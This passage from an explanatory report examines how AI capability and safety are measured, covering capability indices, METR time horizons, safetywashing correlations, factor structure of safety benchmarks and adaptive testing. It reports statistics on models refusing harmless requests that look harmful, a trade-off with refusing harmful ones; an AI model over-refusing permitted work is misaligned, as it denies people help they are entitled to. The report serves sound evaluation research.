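Steeper slopes don't cause a bend if the index estimates them correctly, because the equation allows for them. But the penalty on extreme values lowers the estimated slopes. Without the penalty, Lewis finds that the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep as the older ones. If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, it will overstate gains on the newer benchmarks by about a third. Roughly, then, the penalty could account for some of a 1.9-fold acceleration but not most of it. Refitting the whole trend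 without the penalty would be a better test, but Lewis reports only the change in slopes.

The index may also have come to measure a different mixture of skills. Suppose older benchmarks test general knowledge, which improves by 6 points every year, and newer ones test reasoning, which improves by 14. Suppose also that large and small models from the same year link the two sets, and that the large ones are equally far ahead in both skills. The linking will then treat a point of knowledge as equal to a point of reasoning. The joined index will rise by 6 points a year while the older benchmarks supply most of the evidence and by 14 once the newer ones do, even though progress in neither skill has accelerated.

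Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks the finding on three other measures. For each measure, the report fits eight curves to the early data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then compares how well they predict the next six months, adds another data point, and repeats.

| Measure | Result | How changing tests could explain it |
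|---|---|---|
| ECI | Acceleration | Newer benchmarks have steeper slopes and favour reasoning |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Acceleration | The one main benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the others |
| METR time horizon | Acceleration | The task suite joins short and long tasks with different slopes |
| WeirdML, a coding test | None | It is one benchmark, so there is no join |

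On the three measures that accelerated, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The explanations in the last column are Lewis's. They fit all four results, including the measure that did not accelerate, but he describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

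Epoch AI explains the WeirdML result differently. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might not show a real acceleration. For both reasons, it does little to settle the disagreement over whether progress accelerated.

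The mathematics index is harder to dismiss than the ECI because it uses results on individual questions, each with its own difficulty and slope. But three of the four measures depend mainly on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models intensively because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. On present evidence, an acceleration in mathematics and programming is more likely than not, but a general one is much less certain.

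### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon so that people could understand AI capability in human terms. Their formula has the same structure as the others in this section:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The main difference is that task difficulty is measured by human working time instead of other models' results, which gives the scale an outside reference that linked benchmarks lack.

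METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's later data, the doubling time for recent models is about three and a half months. This looks like independent support for the bend in the ECI. Ho and colleagues also found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85).

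Lewis replies that the two measures may share a flaw. METR's suite joins SWAA, a set of very short software actions, to HCAST, a set of longer software tasks. The success rate rises faster once models can do about 25% of the tasks, roughly where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply because they require many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore look faster once models reached the longer tasks.

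The curve used to estimate time horizons clearly has the wrong shape somewhere, because a model can lower its time horizon by passing more tasks. Changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The formula has one slope for all tasks, and failures on easy tasks make that slope shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

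Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

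This correction seems to strengthen the case for an acceleration. Ho and colleagues convert capability to time horizons with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 46 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so models spent most of that period in the range where extra task length adds little difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes less than a year later, in the range where difficulty rises steeply. Progress therefore sped up more when measured by difficulty for AI than when measured in minutes. Lewis's objection still needs its own test, because it is about how sharply the tasks separate models, and Fithian's correction only adjusts for how hard they are.

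METR has since had to extend the suite. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Adding such tasks makes the suite more realistic but creates another join, with the same difficulties.

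### Joining school tests across grades

Education researchers face these difficulties when they measure pupils' progress over many years. A test for third-graders would be far too easy for eighth-graders, so test designers link the tests for neighbouring grades, often through questions that appear on both. Psychometricians call this vertical scaling.

Small errors in the links can accumulate. If each link makes the next test's unit 10% too large, the unit is 61% too large after five links, and children appear to learn faster and faster. If each link makes the unit 10% too small, it is 41% too small after five links, and children's learning appears to slow down.

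Lewis considers vertical scaling the closest human parallel to the ECI and describes it as notoriously difficult. Depending on the method, differences between pupils grow or shrink in higher grades, as on the old and new forms of the California Achievement Test. There is little evidence to decide which result is right.

The AI data are in some ways worse than school data. The ECI treats each of about 50 benchmarks as a single item and covers about 200 models, most of which have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. But AI data have the large advantage that evaluators can run a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark, if the model is still available, while a child can't return to third grade to take a new test. Doing this systematically would show whether older and newer benchmarks put the same models in the same order, with similar gaps between them. It would help only with benchmarks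 on which the older models score above the floor, so evaluators would need some benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI in its system cards, which it publishes with new models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an index of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these with Epoch AI's public data, but few scores connect the two sets, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable to the public ones. It looks for acceleration by fitting a line in two segments and dividing the later slope by the earlier one, much as Ho and colleagues did.

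METR used this index to examine whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and found that benchmark progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). According to Globaia, this figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's broader estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times.

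Outsiders can't reproduce an index built from a company's internal benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Such an index could also overstate progress if the company chooses its training methods by their scores on those benchmarks.

Epoch AI's public index allows a rough check. Anthropic's models gained 12.9 points a year on it between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They then gained 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as much, between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Ending with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 instead lowers the ratio to 1.4. These calculations use only the first and last model in each period, and the scores are uncertain by around 2 or 3 points. The change is still in the same direction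 as METR's finding, and the calculations don't use any of Anthropic's internal tests. Joining benchmarks from before and after 2024 is also less of a problem here, because almost all of the time compared falls after the join.

### What a chain for safety would need

The studies of safety benchmarks in the previous section don't provide such a chain. Spagliardi and colleagues, for example, fitted each benchmark separately, so a θ of 3 on one is not the same level of safety as a θ of 3 on another. HELM Safety already has results for about 80 models on several benchmarks, so a lack of models shared between benchmarks is not the main obstacle.

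Scores in the useful range are harder to find. Epoch AI's indices for particular fields, such as mathematics, require a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, so at most ten fall in that range. A safety chain would need harder tests on which the safest current models often fail, and some older models would have to take them too.

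Joining benchmarks also requires "harder" to mean the same thing from one test to the next. A new mathematics benchmark can contain more difficult problems of a familiar kind, but a harder safety test may use a new method of attack or put a model in charge of a long task instead of asking it a question. If models that resist harmful requests well are no better than others at staying within their authority, results on one kind of test are a poor guide to results on the other, and a scale linking them would have no clear meaning. A higher score would also have to mean a better result on every test, and evaluators would have to use comparable safeguards and harnesses for old and new models.

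Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is closely related to safety because it combines benchmarks of cybersecurity skills. But it measures what models can do, and a higher score may mean more danger. It doesn't measure whether a model would help an attacker.

Epoch AI scales its index for each field, including the Cyber ECI, to the same level as the general ECI. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall therefore does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. A safety index scaled the same way could identify models that are safer or less safe than others of similar capability. But even with perfect safety tests, it could not show whether safety as a whole was falling behind capability, because the scaling would remove most of the difference between the two trends.

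## Do safety benchmarks measure something other than capability?

Some safety benchmarks measure little besides capability, so their scores rise with capability even if nobody works on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first broad check of this in *Safetywashing*. The title is their word for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

Ren and colleagues started with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, which cover areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They standardized each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then found the weighted sum on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then oriented the scores on every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated each benchmark's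 rank correlation with capability.

| Safety area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Pleasing human users | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | Three sets of attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
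| Lacking dangerous knowledge | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability about as strongly as math scores on two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate with each other (0.815). About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had high correlations with capability.

If a safety test measures capability, a chart of capability and safety scores compares capability with itself. The two lines will rise together, and the gap between them will depend on how hard each test is.

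Ren and colleagues want researchers to look for differential safety progress, meaning safety improvements that are disproportionate to improvements in everything else. If greater capability alone would raise a safety score from 60 to 70, and a new model scores 75, only the last 5 points are differential progress.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety test is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random numbers would also have a correlation near 0. Noise can also make a capability test look like it measures something else. If a test's true correlation with capability is 0.8 but three quarters of the variation in its scores is noise, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4, around the level that Ren and colleagues treat as low. A strongly negative correlation also shows that a test is related to capability. WMDP scores follow capability as closely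 as TruthfulQA scores do, but in the opposite direction.

### Objections to the correlations

Newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety training, as shash42 pointed out in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the paper. The correlation between capability and safety scores might therefore reflect the history of AI development more than what the benchmark measures. Someone could also lower the correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and capability tests.

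If developers found the training methods that adamk and colleagues hope for, which would tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, good safety tests would also correlate highly with capability. A high correlation can therefore mean either that the test measures capability or that developers have succeeded in making their most capable models the safest.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, questioned the paper's use of both correlation and slope. If a safety score rises linearly with capability from 90.0% to 90.5%, the correlation is 1, but the gain is too small to advertise as a breakthrough, so the size of the change matters as well as the correlation.

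What should count as safety also depends on the question being asked. A model that stops giving false medical advice because it knows more medicine is less dangerous to patients, even if no safety researcher contributed. Ren and colleagues reply that such problems will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on the ones that won't. That is a sensible way to direct research, but the better medical advice should still count as evidence that models are becoming safer, though not that safety research is keeping pace.

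### Dangerous knowledge scored in reverse

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a correct answer lowers its safety score. If P is the share of correct answers, the safety score in log-odds is

ln((1 − P)/P) = −ln(P/(1 − P))

which is the knowledge score with its sign reversed. Suppose a model's general knowledge and its dangerous knowledge both rise by 1 logit, from 50% to 73% correct. On a chart, capability goes from 50% to 73% and safety from 50% to 27%, so a gap of 46 points opens. In log-odds the gap grows by 2 although the model learned only 1 logit's worth, because the chart counts the learning once as capability and again as lost safety.

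There is a case for scoring knowledge this way. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and argue that GPT-5 may count as worse than GPT-2 because it could help design weapons and GPT-2 could not. WMDP is useful for estimating how much harm a model could do without safeguards, but it is a poor measure of whether developers are getting better at making models behave well.

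Refusals complicate the score further, since WMDP scores a model that declines to answer the same as one that doesn't know. Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training (unlearning). As shash42 noted, if they did this to their most capable models, the correlation with capability could become positive. Plotting dangerous knowledge as a separate line is clearer than averaging it into a safety score.

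### How many traits a safety suite measures

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for the traits behind eight safety benchmarks, which together had 5,255 items. They ran up to 192 models, from small open ones to commercial systems by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They dropped items without valid answers and items on which every model got the same mark, which left 5,067. They then fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, so every model received one trait estimate per benchmark.

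They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid mark on every item, to find a small number of underlying traits (factors) that could produce the observed correlations. If safety were one trait, a single factor should reproduce the correlations well. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, and its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06, was 0.32. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. With three factors, the CFI, another measure of fit, reached 0.97, above the usual threshold of 0.95. The RMSEA stayed above 0.06 however many factors they used.

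| Factor | Benchmarks | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Declining harmful requests |
| Refusal strictness, opposite end | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Truthful answers, and declining harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Declining harmful requests, and handling sensitive health questions |

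HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that decline more harmful requests also tend to decline more harmless ones. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) and moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65). AHB, which disguises harmful requests in literary and other humanistic styles, correlates negatively with TruthfulQA (−0.56).

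The evidence against a single safety trait is strong. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all the items at once instead of one benchmark at a time, one trait again predicted the answers of models left out of the fit much less accurately than two. A third trait is less certain. Adding it improved those predictions less than half as much as adding the second, and two traits were better than three by one common criterion.

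"Contextual harm" is also a doubtful name for the third factor. The factor depends on just two benchmarks, and one of them, AdvBench, consists of plain harmful requests. They are also the only two in the suite that use string matching, which looks for set phrases in an answer, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The study included no capability tests, so it can't show whether the truthfulness factor mostly measures knowledge, though Ren and colleagues' result for TruthfulQA suggests that it could.

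### How weights set the direction of an average

When some safety scores rise and others fall, the trend in their average depends on the weight each test gets. In this made-up example, a developer makes a model more cautious. Two similar tests measure refusal of harmful requests, and one measures willingness to answer harmless ones.

| Score | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Declines harmful requests, test A | 70% | 90% |
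| Declines harmful requests, test B | 70% | 90% |
| Answers harmless requests | 90% | 60% |
| Average of the three tests | 77% | 80% |
| Average of the two behaviours | 80% | 75% |

Safety rises if each test counts equally and falls if each behaviour does. With a share w of the weight on refusing harmful requests, the change in the average is

20w − 30(1 − w) = 50w − 30

which is positive only if w is above 0.6. Averaging the three tests puts w at 0.67, simply because someone happened to build two tests of the same behaviour. If all the tests had moved in the same direction, no set of positive weights could have reversed the trend.

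Reversing the third test would make all three agree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed OR-Bench-Hard, and the average correlation among it, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rose from −0.18 to 0.78. A short test can estimate the resulting score much more reliably. But the score then rewards a model for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness rather than safety. In the example, it would rise from 50% to 73%.

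One could base the weights on how people use models. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, a difference of 13 points. These requests made up 0.05% and 5.93% of queries in a collection of real conversations. By this formula, the model would give an unsafe answer about self-harm in 11 of every million queries and produce unwanted sexual content in about 9,000, or roughly 800 times as many. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own formula.

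With such weights, the safety trend would mostly follow sexual content. Weighting by severity could instead make the trend follow rare requests for help with weapons. This requires benchmarks that distinguish levels of harm, but only 36 of the 210 in the review do, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principle. Behaviours that no benchmark tests get a weight of zero under any weighting scheme.

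### Separating safety from reasoning inside one benchmark

A single benchmark can also mix traits. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) describes a method for finding such mixtures, developed by a non-profit AI research institute. It uses multidimensional item response theory, which gives each model several traits and lets each item depend on them to different degrees. With two traits, a common version of the formula is

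P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where σ is the same S-curve as before, d is how easy the item is, and a₁ and a₂ are how strongly it depends on each trait. An item with a large a₁ and an a₂ near 0 tests only the first.

Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. The method received no labels for what each benchmark was meant to test, but it still found two main traits, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how some of the benchmarks correlate with each trait. The direction of a fitted trait is arbitrary, so the signs of Ai2's safety correlations are reversed here to make higher mean safer.

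| Benchmark | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ is a clear example of a safety benchmark that measures reasoning. One of its questions, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias. But a model also has to keep track of who did what, so a weak model may fail without being biased.

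Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 items, 250 are harmless requests that check for excessive refusal. Scores on these items track reasoning more than safety, even though the benchmark as a whole looks like a nearly pure safety test. Scores on HarmBench's copyright items, such as a request for the lyrics of a famous song, also track reasoning more than safety. A model that gets better at reasoning could therefore score higher on either benchmark without becoming less willing to help with harmful requests.

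BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of answers it had not seen, compared with 70% for a simpler method that used each model's average on the benchmark. This supports the idea that the items depend on more than one trait. The single safety trait is compatible with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' finding of at least two, because Ai2's safety suite is mostly jailbreaks and harmful requests and leaves out TruthfulQA. Ai2 notes that other benchmarks could produce other traits, and that all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

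Models' answers alone also don't determine how to separate the two traits, so analysts would need an extra rule to plot a trend for each. Suppose we replace the safety trait θ₂ with θ₂ + 0.5θ₁ and each item's a₁ with a₁ − 0.5a₂. Every prediction stays the same, but a gain of 1 unit in reasoning now also counts as a gain of half a unit in safety. Requiring the traits to be uncorrelated would exclude this change, but it would also assume an answer to whether more capable models tend to be safer.

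### Traits that can be too high or too low

In the usual formulas, more capability never makes a model worse at a task, and a model can't have too much safety. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is wrong for propensities, meaning a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless model picks the $500 gamble and a timid one takes the $10, and both are mistakes because the $30 gamble is worth the most.

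Their formula therefore gives each item a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. A model is likely to pass if its propensity θ lies between them:

P(pass) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

As θ rises, the first S-curve climbs and the second falls, which makes a hill. The constant A brings the top of the hill to 100%, and an adjustment to the slope a keeps the chance of a pass near 50% at both limits. If the upper limit is infinitely high, the second curve drops out and the ordinary two-parameter formula remains. For the gamble, with limits of −3 and 1 and a basic slope of 1, the results are:

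| Risk aversion (θ) | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| −4 | 17% |
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |

If the trait is caution about requests, and three generations of a model are at −4, −1 and 2, their scores on a suitable test would be 17%, 100% and 17%. Someone using an ordinary analysis would conclude that the third generation was as reckless as the first. But it is too cautious, so a developer who responded by adding caution would make it worse. HarmBench in effect tests for too little caution, and OR-Bench-Hard for too much. A well-judged model passes both, but the negative correlation between their scores suggests that many models gain on one by losing on the other.

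To test the method, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted 12 models to show different levels of four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions beyond their knowledge. The prompts specified one of seven levels, from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and propensity, the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the prompted levels. This shows that the method can detect a deliberate change in behaviour, though a model instructed to be reckless may differ from one that became reckless in training.

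Adding propensities to capability measures also helped slightly in predicting which questions models would get right on benchmarks outside the predictor's training data. The chance that the predictor ranked a random pass above a random failure rose by 1.9 percentage points on average. The gain might be larger for agents on long tasks, where a model's tendencies have more opportunities to affect the outcome, but the study didn't test this.

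Setting the limits is a weak point of this approach. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended it to 28 propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism. One language model wrote items to fit particular limits, and another judged each item's limits without seeing the intended ones. Both judged limits matched the intended ones exactly for only 30.5% of items, although both were within one level for 83.2%. A difference of one level can matter a lot. In the gambling example, moving the upper limit from 1 to 2 raises the chance of a pass at θ = 2 from 17% to 52%. The battery has not yet produced estimates for any AI model, so there are no trends in these propensities to compare with capability.

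### Subtracting capability from a safety score

One way to remove the effect of capability from safety scores is to predict each model's safety score from its capability score, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. A model that scores 80 on safety when others of similar capability score 70 would get +10. This removes only the part of capability that the capability test measures.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, used simulations to show how badly this can go wrong. For example, suppose two supposed safety tests, S and T, measure nothing but capability. In each, 80% of the variation in scores is real and the rest is random error. The capability test C is somewhat noisier, at 70%. The correlation between S and T is then 0.80, and each has a correlation of 0.75 with C. Removing C leaves a correlation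 of

(0.80 − 0.75 × 0.75)/(1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.55

S and T share only the capability that C didn't measure, but an analyst would conclude that they share a substantial safety trait. With a perfect measure of capability, the result would be 0. Testing more models only makes the false result look more certain. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the rate of false conclusions could approach 100% with large samples and moderately reliable tests. Saturation makes this worse, because differences in capability that a saturated test doesn't detect end up in the safety score.

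Wang, Han and colleagues (2026; not the Wang who simulated ceiling effects) applied this kind of correction to safety benchmarks for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They ranked up to 22 models on each test and removed what they could predict from the models' ranks on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge. After this correction, AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. Knowledge is unlikely to explain this, since the jailbreak test had almost no correlation with it before the correction (0.08). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is decent evidence that they capture a real tendency, though a narrower one than safety.

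AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can look well behaved. Correcting for MMLU and GPQA scores may not remove this effect, because those benchmarks test knowledge rather than tool use.

The study also shows that such results are unstable when few models are tested. With seven models, AgentHarm seemed to trade off against the ability to recognise harmless agent behaviour as harmless, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

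The correction has an even more basic flaw when applied to trends. If capability and safety both rise by the same amount every year, capability predicts safety perfectly and nothing remains after the subtraction, whether capability produced the safety gains or developers achieved them through separate work. Comparing versions of one model with and without a particular kind of safety training would help distinguish these explanations, but it would measure only the effect of that training and not the progress of the whole field.

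It is better to keep capability out of the safety score from the start, as Ren and colleagues show with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose model A is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right, while model B is 100% confident and gets 90% right. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. But on the Brier score, the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, B does better, with 0.10 against A's 0.24 (lower is better). When a model is equally confident in every answer, the score splits into two parts:

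Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

For A this is 0 + 0.24, and for B it is 0.01 + 0.09. B scores better only because of the second part, which depends on accuracy alone. The square root of the first part is the calibration error. Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with calibration error. Dropping the second part therefore removes most of the influence of capability without a separate capability test. It is harder to remove that influence from measures of refusal, because a model has to understand a request before it can judge whether answering would cause harm.

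## Can adaptive tests and new items keep measurement going?

An adaptive test picks each item to suit the model taking it, so a strong model does not have to work through hundreds of easy items. Evaluators first estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item in a pool from other models' results. The test then runs in a loop:

1. Estimate the model's θ from its answers so far, starting from a neutral guess such as 0.
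2. Give it the unused item with the most information at that estimate, usually a discriminating item that the model has about an even chance of passing.
3. Update the estimate with the new answer.
4. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In this made-up run, the pool has several items at every half-unit of difficulty from −3 to 3, all with a discrimination of 2. The prior for θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

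| Item | Difficulty | Result | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Pass | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.0 | Pass | 1.26 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.5 | Fail | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.0 | Pass | 1.25 | 0.46 |

After each pass the model gets a harder item, and after the failure it gets an easier one. Lowering the standard error to 0.2 would take about 22 more items chosen this way, or about 67 chosen at random, because most random items would be much too easy or too hard for this model.

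*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a working system that gives each model between 30 and 500 items. It picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that it doesn't rely too much on one kind of question. The study used results from more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, estimates of ability (θ) from 41 of the 5,600 items differed from the full-pool estimates by 0.157 on average, on a scale where models ranged from about −3 to 3.

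### Fluid Benchmarking

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) compared adaptive tests with ordinary ones on efficiency, validity, variance and saturation. The researchers calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during their initial training. A model should generally improve during this training, so a good test should show a steady rise.

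| Measure | Number of items | Random items, raw score | Random items, θ | Adaptive items, θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jitter (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Steadiness (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Rank error, the measure of validity, is the average number of places by which a model's rank differs between two benchmarks of the same capability. Jitter, the measure of variance, is the total up-and-down movement of the training curve divided by its net change, so a smooth climb scores about 1. Steadiness, the measure of saturation, is the rank correlation between training time and test result, which is 1 if each version of the model does better than the one before.

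Ten adaptive items did almost as well as 500 random ones on all three measures. The middle column separates the effects of the method's two parts. Most of the improvement in rank error comes from replacing the raw score with θ. When there are many items, most of the reduction in jitter comes from choosing them adaptively.

Adaptive tests also largely avoided faulty items, which tend to have low discrimination. Random selections of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selections. The number of items needed to reach a fixed precision changed during training. For one model, it rose from about 20 at the start to more than 80 midway.

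The results on saturation are encouraging, but they come from fairly weak models. During the last 30% of one model's training, its raw score on HellaSwag fluctuated around the same level while its θ kept rising. The adaptive test could detect this progress because HellaSwag still had items that were hard for a model with 7 billion parameters. The largest model in the study had 65 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show what would happen with a leading model that passes nearly every item.

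### Adaptive safety tests

Spagliardi and colleagues tried the same method on their six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and checked whether a short test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. The table gives the number of items at which the adaptive test first reached a rank correlation of 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench.

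| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

AIR-Bench can be cut from 5,694 items to six, but the resulting correlation of 0.91 allows many small ranking errors. If a ranking of ten models had first and second place swapped, third and fourth swapped, and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94. A six-item test can therefore distinguish a very safe model from an unsafe one, but it can't reliably compare two similar models. Random selection did as well with around 50 items, so much of the reduction is possible because AIR-Bench has many redundant items.

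On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test did not reach it even with 3,000. A likely reason is too little calibration data. Setting ten models aside left only 19 to calibrate thousands of items, so many of the items the adaptive test picked probably appeared highly discriminating by chance. Estimating θ from random items with the same calibration worked well (0.97), which suggests that the problem was the choice of items. But the adaptive test did not fail on WMDP, which had equally few models, so the lack of calibration data can't be the whole explanation.

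Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well short tests predicted a model's full score, a harder task than reproducing a ranking. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten-item adaptive tests had 18–34% less error than random selections of the same length. With 25 items the advantage shrank to 4–21%, and by 50 items random selection matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the study's eight benchmarks. When they combined all eight benchmarks into one score, random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptively chosen ones.

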